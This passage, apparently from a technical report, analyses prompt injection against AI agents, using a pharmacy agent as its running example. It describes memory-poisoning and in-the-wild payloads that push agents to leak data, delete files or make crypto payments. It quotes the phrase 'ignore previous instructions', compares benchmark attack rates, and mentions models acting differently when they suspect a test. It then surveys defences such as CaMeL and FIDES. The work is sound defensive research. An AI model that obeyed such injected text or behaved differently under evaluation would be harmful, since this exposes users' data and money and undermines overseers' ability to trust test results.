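Most of these attacks end with the session, but if an agent saves notes for later, an injection can add a note that the host loads in sessions unrelated to the original email. Radware, a security company, demonstrated this in ChatGPT with an attack it called ZombieAgent. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, an email or file could plant a lasting instruction in ChatGPT's memory. It could also make ChatGPT leak data from a connected mailbox or spread the attack to other people. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025, but Radware did not explain how OpenAI fixed it.

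Suppose a suspicious email gets the pharmacy's agent to save a note that all refrigerator reports should also go to an outside address. The pharmacist deletes the email the next day, but the note remains. Three weeks later, the refrigerator fails and the agent sends the report to the attacker too. If the note doesn't include its source, the model can't distinguish it from one the pharmacist dictated.

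Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that everything may look normal both when the text enters memory and when it takes effect. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions, so how well current products protect against them is largely unmeasured.

### Attempts on real users

EchoLeak, the Gemini invitations, the Comet attack, the deceptive descriptions, the signs and ZombieAgent were all demonstrations by researchers, mostly on test accounts or equipment they controlled. There is also evidence that real attackers have tried such attacks, but much less evidence that they have succeeded.

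In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each reported finding injected instructions on public web pages. Some were pranks, and others were meant to manipulate search results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint's examples included text meant to make agents delete files, steal access keys or make a $5,000 payment. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Searches for such text also return many harmless pages, which Google notes include research papers and security articles about the attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) describes such text as a growing source of tension between websites and the automated systems that read them.

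In July the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns against AI agents (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). One used a website for a fake programming library, with hidden instructions for agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Four of the 26 models that Zscaler tested in a sandbox made the payment. The website was a real attack, but it has no confirmed victim, because the attacker's wallet had received some money but never the amount the site requested (SC Media, *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

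The catalogue of MCP attacks lists one package in circulation, postmark-mcp, as a tool that became malicious after users had approved it. In that case the software supplier was dishonest, which is a different problem from a stranger's email redirecting an agent.

The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that agents are safe. A leak like ShadowLeak may leave no record the victim can find, and a person who receives false advice may never connect it to a web page the agent read. Agents with access to payments and mailboxes are also recent, so criminals have had little time to learn which attacks work.

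### What triggers change

EchoLeak needed no click, but it worked only after the employee asked Copilot a question, and the Gemini attacks worked only after the user asked about meetings or email. If arriving mail starts a run, the attacker doesn't have to wait for the user to ask anything. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an injection may work without any input from the user.

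The sender also chooses when the agent runs. An email sent to the pharmacy at six on Saturday evening starts a run immediately, 39 hours before the pharmacist arrives on Monday. An agent that wakes every thirty minutes gives the attacker only slightly less control, since it delays the run by at most half an hour. The attacker can also send ten versions of the email and get ten runs, each a new chance for the model to make a mistake.

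Nassi and colleagues' scale shows part of the effect. They score six factors from 0 to 3, including the attacker's equipment and the action required from the user, and average them. An attack scores 2 for user action if it depends on a common request, such as a question about recent emails, and 3 if it needs no action at all. An attack with a total of 14 therefore rises to 15, and its average from

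14 / 6 ≈ 2.33 to 15 / 6 = 2.5

which moves it from "likely" to "very likely", the category that begins at 2.4. The scale has no factor for whether anyone is present to notice that something has gone wrong.

The model also has less to check a hostile instruction against when there is no user request. If the pharmacist asks for a summary of an email, sending a patient list is plainly not part of the task. But a run started by an event has only its standing instructions, such as "handle supplier correspondence", and a false request from a supplier fits those much better.

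Asking a person to approve risky actions is harder as well. Meta recommends supervision for agents that meet all three of its conditions, but admits that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for a background process. If the agent waits from Saturday to Monday for approval, it may miss a real emergency. But the host can identify what started a run, so it can give fewer tools to a run that begins with a stranger's email than to one that begins with the pharmacist's request.

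An attacker can also target the trigger decision. The threshold rule uses a probability that the model estimates partly from text the attacker wrote. The attacker can describe a newsletter as an emergency, or persuade the agent that a real problem has been solved. If somebody broke into the supplier's account and falsely wrote that Tuesday's vaccine delivery was back on schedule, the agent might drop its warning, and the pharmacist would have no reason to postpone Wednesday's clinic.

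## How often injected instructions succeed, with and without training and filtering

Researchers estimate how likely an agent is to follow instructions in a hostile email by attacking it many times and counting the successes, since nobody can tell by inspecting the model. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, largely because the tests use different attacks, channels and host applications.

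### Three measures

- *Task success without attack* is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- *Task success under attack* is the share it completes when something it reads contains an injection.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

A low attack success rate means little without the other two measures. Suppose the pharmacy's agent handles 90 of every 100 supplier emails correctly. The pharmacist installs a strict filter that cuts the attack success rate to 0%, but the agent now handles only 40 of every 100 emails correctly. The pharmacist would probably remove the filter within a week because the agent mishandles so many emails.

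### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, set the pattern for many later tests. Each case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask for a summary of the day's emails, one of which tells the agent to forward a security code. Software then checks the simulated mailbox to see whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's goal, or both. The benchmark has 97 tasks and 629 such combinations, in areas such as email, banking and travel (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026, *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*). The tasks also run without an injection, so researchers can measure how much an attack or a defence interferes with normal work.

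AgentDojo's standard attacks are now a poor guide to how current models compare. Fixed security tests go out of date quickly because attacks and defences keep changing. Anthropic's main injection figures for its 2026 models come from newer tests by the security company Gray Swan. Later researchers kept AgentDojo's combination of task and attack but added human attackers, real accounts and more places to hide the injected text.

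### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 by attacking 13 models, without knowing which model was which. The 41 scenarios involved software tools, coding and computer screens.

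In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox. To succeed, the attacker must get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counts as a success only if the agent takes the harmful action and gives no sign of it in its answer.

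Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are shares of all attempts, including those that participants saw fail and never submitted for judging. The 8,648 successes make up 3.2% of all attempts, and counting only submissions would raise that overall rate to 12.8%.

The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using software tools, which most resemble the pharmacy's. The rate was 4.8% for those agents, compared with 3.1% for agents using a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

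An attacker doesn't need to know which model the pharmacy uses. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Unlike a stranger writing to the pharmacy, the participants saw the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed. The paper therefore calls its rates an upper bound, but only for attacks with a single message. A real attacker could read the agent's reply and write again.

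### LivePI: real accounts and channels

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested OpenClaw on a server with a real Gmail inbox, chat accounts, web access and a small cryptocurrency wallet, all under the researchers' control. The attacker's goals included forwarding a summary of the inbox and transferring money. The researchers checked for actual effects, such as a sent email or a completed payment. The table shows attack success rates for five models, in percent:

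| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 50 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Group chat | 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Local files | 50 | 0 | 12 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 169 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |

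The group-chat attacks always worked, at least partly because OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user. The models had little to distinguish these messages from the user's own. Group chat accounted for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Opus 4.6. Excluding group chat, 3 of 154 attacks on the model succeeded, or 1.9%. Correcting the label might have protected Opus 4.6 more than any improvement to the model.

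The email results are closer to the pharmacy's situation but include only 50 cases per model. Opus 4.6 failed once, which is consistent with a true failure rate from under 1% to about 10%.

### INFUSE: attacks hidden in files and program output

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a command line. The 56 attacks were hidden in file names, file contents, settings, archives and program output that the agents came across during 40 long tasks. Across 19 models and 26,220 attacked runs, the average attack success rate was 19.6% according to a language model judge and 15.4% according to automatic checks for traces such as stolen files. For the 18 models with results in both conditions, average task success was 63.2% without attacks and 52.7% with them.

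The judge's scores for five models show why all three measures are needed:

| Model | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 94.3% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 87.8% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 52.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 62.6% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 69.3% | 41.9% |

GPT-5's rates of task completion and attack success under attack add up to 120.6%, so in at least 20.6% of attacked runs it completed the user's task and also did what the attacker wanted. It often treated the injected instructions as a necessary step in the work. In those runs, a user who checked only the finished work would have noticed nothing wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much harder to redirect, but it still completed 22 percentage points fewer tasks under attack than without it.

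Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking the low rate as evidence that the model resists attacks.

The host application also affected whether attacks worked. The main tests used a minimal harness, and when the researchers repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, only 22.4% worked. Some of this drop may be due to chance, since an attack that works once can fail on a second try with the same model and software.

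### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's are the most detailed on injections. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results from the Opus 5 card, all from the same Gray Swan benchmark:

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
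|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not quoted | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not quoted | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not quoted | 20.8% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Opus 5.5, which followed in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card.

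OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 separates attacks typed into the chat from those that arrive through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the chat attacks had a low success rate and that those arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The pharmacy has to worry mainly about the second kind.

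According to VentureBeat, Google claims in its Gemini 3 model card that the model resists injected instructions better than earlier models did, but doesn't give absolute attack success rates. Without those rates, a claim that attacks succeed half as often could mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%.

Even results for the same model can differ widely. Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 0.5% per attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports that the rate was 7.03% in a coding environment where Gray Swan's software adapted its attacks. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced that to 2.09%. A difference in testing alone could therefore make one company's model seem 14 times as safe as another's. Anyone comparing cards would need to know which attacks the developers used, how many attempts they allowed, and whether the safeguards were on.

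The table is a fairer comparison because all seven models faced the same benchmark, though one of the competing developers published the table in its own card. Gray Swan also gives developers the attacks that beat their own models in its competition. Training on those attacks may help a model resist similar ones more than new ones.

Models may also behave differently when they treat a situation as a possible test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2, released in November, produced more statements that they might be in a test than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

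### Injections on the public web

Attack success rates don't measure how often the pharmacy's agent will meet an injection. Khodayari's April 2026 study searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After excluding articles and tutorials about injection, it found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses.

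Website owners had placed about 81% of these on their own sites. Only 1.8% came from users' comments and similar posts, the route used in the Comet demonstration. With two additional sources, the study had 15,387 injections to sort by purpose. Some have more than one:

| Purpose | Injections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Telling them to output random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Forbidding AI training on a page |
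| Detecting bots | 3,096 | Asking any AI to include a certain word |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Telling an AI to ignore its instructions |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | Requesting a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | Asking for hidden secrets |

Most people who wrote these injections seem to be annoyed by automated visitors or hoping for free advertising. Only 13 injections were attempts to steal data, mostly the system's own instructions.

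The study also had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. Small models followed the injected text in 8% of trials when given the page as plain text. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML, perhaps because the markup revealed that the text was hidden. But long HTML pages exceeded some models' context windows, so part of that difference comes from runs that failed. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

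Eight pages per million is a minimum, because a phrase search misses injections that are disguised or written in most other languages. The archive also leaves out private mailboxes, where an attacker can choose the victim. Khodayari cites a Google report of a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Training the model

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, an approach called an *instruction hierarchy*. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, and text from tools has no authority of its own. In a training example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the inbox. Training rewards the model for summarising the email without forwarding anything. Training also has to include harmless requests, so the model doesn't learn to ignore them too.

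In *adversarial training*, researchers or attack software find injections that work, and the developer trains the model to resist them. The competition produced thousands of these injections.

It is hard to measure how much training or filtering helps, because developers change many things between models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Training against injections may explain much of that drop, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of other improvements.

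A model's general ability only weakly predicts how well it resists injected instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have nearly the same score on a difficult science test, but their attack success rates in the competition were 8.5% and 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training matter more than general ability. But training a model specifically to resist injections does not guarantee that it will. Meta built SecAlign-70B for this purpose, yet it belonged to a group of open-weight models that were generally easier to attack than Claude and GPT.

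### Marking text and adding instructions

A host can also help the model recognise outside text without retraining it. The host can put labels around an email or add a special character between the email's words, and tell the model to treat anything marked this way only as information. It can add a general warning about injections to the standing instructions.

Nguyen and colleagues compared such defences on a set of cases where undefended agents did especially badly. Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, tested similar ones on three small models that managed computer networks:

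| Defence | Attack success in *INFUSE* | Unsafe actions in *NetInjectBench* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 82.5% |
| Warning in the instructions | 14.3% | 25.6% |
| Marked outside text | About 26% | 18.3% |
| Paraphrased outside text | About 42% | Not tested |
| General-purpose safety filter | About 44% | Not tested |
| Second call to a model, which checks the action | Not tested | 10.0% |

Warnings and marks helped a lot, but which one worked better differed between the two tests. The exact wording and the choice of models probably matter more than the type of defence. The safety filters, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, did little, perhaps because they were built to catch harmful conversations rather than instructions hidden in files.

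The effect on task success also varies by model. The warning reduced Gemma-3-12B's task success by 16.9 percentage points, and marking reduced it by 18.3. But the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task success by 42.4 points, probably because the agent did less work on the attackers' instructions. Developers therefore have to test a warning on the model they plan to use.

### Detectors and false alarms

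A *detector* is a separate program that looks for injections in incoming text or in what the agent is doing. If it finds one, the host can remove the text, stop the run or ask the user. Anthropic tested its safeguards for browser agents with software that tried up to 100 attacks in each environment. The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with an older version of the safeguards and 1.4% with a newer one.

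Detectors also block harmless text, especially when it resembles an attack. An email saying "please ignore my previous message" is an ordinary correction, but a simple detector may flag it for the word "ignore". A detector that Hashmi and colleagues trained on two collections of attacks wrongly flagged 65.2% of a set of harmless look-alikes. Adding similar examples to its training data reduced this to 0.6%, while its F1 score on one of the attack collections fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. The 0.6% may be optimistic because the training and test examples came from the same small dataset. If the pharmacy receives twenty harmless emails a day and the detector blocks 1% of them, it will lose about one every five days, possibly one about a late vaccine delivery.

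New attacks are harder to recognise. Hashmi and colleagues used data from LLMail-Inject, a challenge in which people made about 460,000 attempts to redirect an email assistant. About half got past its defences and 10% led to a tool call, but only 0.72% succeeded completely, with the right message going to the right address. When the researchers trained a detector on the challenge's first phase and tested it on the second, its F1 score for predicting which attacks would lead to a tool call was 0.077. With a random mixture of both phases, it was 0.527. Testing on a random mixture can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector will work on new attacks.

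Rules that forbid dangerous actions outright can block legitimate ones too. In *NetInjectBench*, blocking every configuration change reduced unsafe actions to 5.0%, but it also blocked all ten changes that a manager had properly approved. Zhao and colleagues combined a text filter with more detailed rules for tool calls. None of the *LivePI* attacks succeeded, and the system interrupted only 9 of 899 harmless calls. However, they had written some of the rules with these attacks in mind and tested the defence with only one model.

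Attackers who adapt to a defence do better than fixed test sets suggest.

### Two hundred emails

An attacker can send the pharmacy many emails at almost no cost. If each has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.005 and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. An agent that resists 99.5% of attacks therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 200 attempts:

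| Attempts | If each succeeds 0.5% of the time | If each succeeds 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 22% | 10% |
| 200 | 63% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% |

Real attempts aren't fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which a very strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, it would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten and 99% within a hundred. Opus 4.8's rate of 5.5% within 15 attempts is also below the 7.2% expected from independent attempts.

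One likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack never works in 90% of situations and works 5% of the time in the rest. The average success rate is still 0.5% per attempt, but after 200 attempts in each situation, the attacker will have succeeded in only about 10% of them. If a pharmacy is among that 10%, however, the attacker is almost certain to succeed there.

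An attacker who sees what the agent does can keep what works and change the rest, which can make later attempts more dangerous. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Once an attacker has found an email that works, the next copy's chance of success is closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

If an attacker sends the same email to 200 pharmacies that use the same agent with the same settings, an email that fools one may fool most of them. At a 0.5% success rate, the expected number of victims is still one, but the likely outcomes are none or many.

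### How low the rate would have to be

Anthropic's results are the most encouraging. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the rate at which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and Opus 5.5 seems to be at least as resistant. Google's models improved between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's progress looks slower, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers now need more skill or more attempts against the best models, which probably protects many users from casual attacks.

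The true success rate could still be above zero, even though no injection succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, a success rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

A low success rate also protects an agent less when strangers can write to it as often as they like. If the rate halves, an attacker only has to send about twice as many emails to succeed. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 10,000 independent attempts, the rate per attempt would have to be about one in a million. Confirming that rate with reasonable confidence would take about three million attempts, all of them failures, which is eleven times as many attempts as the competition collected for all 13 models combined.

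## System designs that limit what untrusted input can do

No practical test can show that a model resists every hostile email, so some researchers assume that an attacker will eventually fool it. They design the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm. For example, if the model that reads a supplier's email has no tool for sending anything, it cannot carry out an instruction in that email to send out a patient list, even if the instruction fools it.

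In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They think a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model is unlikely to meet this standard, so developers have to give up some of the agent's abilities to meet it.

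### Two models with different jobs

Willison proposed an early design of this kind, the *dual LLM pattern*, in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. The privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output, only a name for it, such as `$email-summary-1`. It can tell ordinary software to show the user the text stored under that name.

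Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the model may return the attacker's address, and the agent then sends the document there. DeepMind's system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), closes this gap by tracking where each value came from.

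### One reply through CaMeL

Suppose the pharmacist writes, "Reply to the supplier with our opening hours." The supplier's latest email asks for the hours and gives its depot's address for the reply. The planner, CaMeL's privileged model, receives the pharmacist's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
email = get_latest_email(sender="orders@supplier.example")
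address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which address should the reply go to?", email, output=EmailAddress)
hours = get_opening_hours()
send_email(to=address, subject="Opening hours", body=hours)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, whose answer must be an email address. It gets the hours from the pharmacy's own records. The interpreter tags each value with a *capability*, which records where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from the email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too. The hours came from the pharmacy, and anyone may read them.

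Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the policy for `send_email`. The policy might allow messages to anyone in the pharmacy's contact list and require the pharmacist's approval for anyone else. If the depot isn't in the list, the pharmacist has to approve the reply before it goes out.

Now suppose the email also contains an order to send Wednesday's patient list to a stranger. Even if the quarantined model follows the order, it can return only an address, and no line of the program opens the bookings. At most, the attacker can make the model return the stranger's address, which isn't in the contact list. If the pharmacist then approved the message by mistake, the stranger would learn only the pharmacy's opening time.

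### CaMeL's results and cost

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark that plants injections in simulated office tasks. The table compares it with the same models undefended. The attack figures are averages over four standard attacks, and the times and token counts come from one of them:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, undefended | Gemini 2.5 Flash with CaMeL | Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | Llama 3.3 70B with CaMeL |
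|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success without attack | 57.6% | 38.0% | 59.8% | 37.0% |
| Task success under attack | 42.7% | 42.5% | 47.7% | 39.3% |
| Attack success rate | 16.9% | 0% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Seconds per task | 11 | 165 | 14 | 105 |
| Input tokens per task | 11,900 | 126,600 | 22,800 | 89,700 |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed about a third fewer tasks when there was no attack. With Gemini, CaMeL and the undefended agent did about equally well under attack, because injections disrupted the undefended agent so often. The pharmacy would therefore notice the drop in completed tasks mainly on days without attacks, which are nearly all days. A reply that takes almost three minutes is fine for email but would be too slow for a customer at the counter.

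He and colleagues tested CaMeL as a competitor to their own defence. Both models they used are now old, and a newer one would probably write better programs. But *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters.

The planner must write code to process a tool's result before it has seen any result, while an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its structure. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL needs tool descriptions that specify the exact output format, which AgentDojo's don't do by default. Adding the formats is a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

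### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that text from outside can't add a tool call to the program and can at most select a branch that the planner has already written. Security researchers call this *control-flow integrity*. CaMeL also guarantees that a value from outside can reach a tool only if the policies allow it. Both guarantees depend on a correct interpreter and on a request that contains no text from the attacker. If the pharmacist pastes part of a hostile email into the request, the planner treats that text as an instruction.

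The guarantee doesn't cover whether the email is true. If someone breaks into the supplier's account and sends a false delivery date, the quarantined model extracts the date correctly, the policy allows it into the calendar, and the pharmacist plans a clinic for a day when there will be no vaccine.

Outside text can also change the content of a permitted message. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, which the user named, but it can rewrite the body of the email. A stricter policy could require approval for any message that contains outside text, but then most of the pharmacy's replies to suppliers would need it.

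Somebody also has to write these policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who calls CaMeL the first defence he has seen that is said to offer strong guarantees, is nervous about leaving that work to users. A forgotten contact left on the pharmacy's list could let a message out.

### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where data came from, but it lets the planner choose each step as it goes along. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two labels that the system attaches to everything the agent processes. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data x and y, only people who may read both can read the result:

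readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the pharmacist and a technician may read the patient bookings, and they and the supplier may read an order. Only the pharmacist and the technician may then read a message based on the bookings and the order, so FIDES blocks the agent from sending it to the supplier. Similarly, the whole message is untrusted if any part of it is.

If this rule were applied simply, one stranger's email would make the agent's whole context untrusted, and the policies would then block every important action. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and puts only the variables' names in the context, as in the dual LLM pattern. If the planner needs something from the email, a quarantined model can extract it in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer. The policies can accept such an answer because it can't contain an instruction, such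 as one to forward the patient list, but the answer may still be wrong.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all of AgentDojo's attacks. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. With the policy checks switched off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner, and attacks succeeded again, because the labels protect the agent only if somebody has written policies that use them.

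### Simpler designs for narrower agents

An agent with a narrow job may not need an interpreter or labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, including the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL's method, and apply them to ten imaginary products. In the pharmacy, they might look like this:

| Pattern | Use in the pharmacy | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as "send the opening hours", and never receives the result | Nothing through an email, since the model doesn't read it |
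| Plan, then execute | The model commits to reading the calendar and emailing the pharmacist before it does either | Change what the email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each email and returns only whether it is an invoice | Get one email filed wrongly |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the email, and the planner handles its answer by name | Change the answer, such as an address |
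| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values in the program, within any policies |
| Context minimisation | The host turns a customer's question into a stock search, then removes the question before the model writes a reply | Affect the search, but not the wording of the reply |

The paper assesses these designs by reasoning through cases and reports no attack success rates. Its cases show how a fixed plan can be too permissive. For example, even if an assistant may only find and move files, an injection could make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

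Meta's Rule of Two can be even simpler to apply, because a developer can check from the settings that an unsupervised agent lacks at least one of three things: untrusted input, private data, and the power to communicate or change something. The limit applies to a session (one continuous context), and Meta allows some agents to switch between combinations partway through. The pharmacy's agent could compare vaccine stocks on several suppliers' websites without access to patient data, then lose its web and email tools for the rest of the session before it opened the bookings. A hostile page could still distort the comparison, but it couldn't make the agent leak the bookings.

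Meta reports no measurements for the rule. Its main drawback is that it limits what an agent can do. This agent, for example, could find the best delivery date but couldn't place the order.

### When the next step depends on the email

The pharmacy's agent found the problem with Wednesday's clinic only because it read the supplier's email and then decided to check the calendar. A planner that saw only the instruction to handle supplier correspondence would have had to foresee the need for that check.

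Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that plans made in advance, as in designs like CaMeL, are brittle because even a harmless surprise, such as a missing program or a discontinued service, can stop the work. Agents in realistic settings therefore often need to change their plans.

Costa and colleagues give a precise test for which tasks a fixed plan can handle. Let D be all the states that the agent's data could be in, and S(d) the set of action sequences, including the final answer, that complete the task when the data are in state d. The task is *data-independent* if at least one sequence works in every state:

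⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Replying to a supplier with the opening hours meets this test if the planner can pass values by name, because the same few calls work whatever the supplier wrote. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" fails because the calls depend on what is on the list. Handling supplier correspondence also fails, since an invoice and a late delivery need different tools.

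According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy, so the benchmark makes fixed plans look better than they would in practice. CaMeL lost about 20 points in the tests by He and colleagues. Because so few tasks require replanning, the inability to replan can explain only about six of those points. The rest probably comes from other difficulties, such as writing code for results the planner hasn't seen.

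A program can handle some data-dependent work if its author writes a branch for each likely case. The pharmacy could prepare one before any email arrives:

```python
kind = ask_quarantined_model("What is this email about?", email,
    output=["late delivery", "invoice", "other"])
if kind == "late delivery":
    new_date = ask_quarantined_model("When will it arrive?", email, output=Date)
    bookings = list_events(start=today, end=new_date)
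    notify_pharmacist(email, new_date, bookings)
else:
    notify_pharmacist(email)
```

The program would have caught the problem with Wednesday's clinic, even though the email started the run and nobody was there to make a request. A sender could cause a false alarm by inventing a delay, but couldn't make the program send the bookings to anyone else. The program is less useful when something unexpected happens. If the supplier recalled a batch of vaccine, the pharmacist would get the email about it, but the agent wouldn't check which patients had received that batch.

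### AttriGuard: would the agent have done this anyway?

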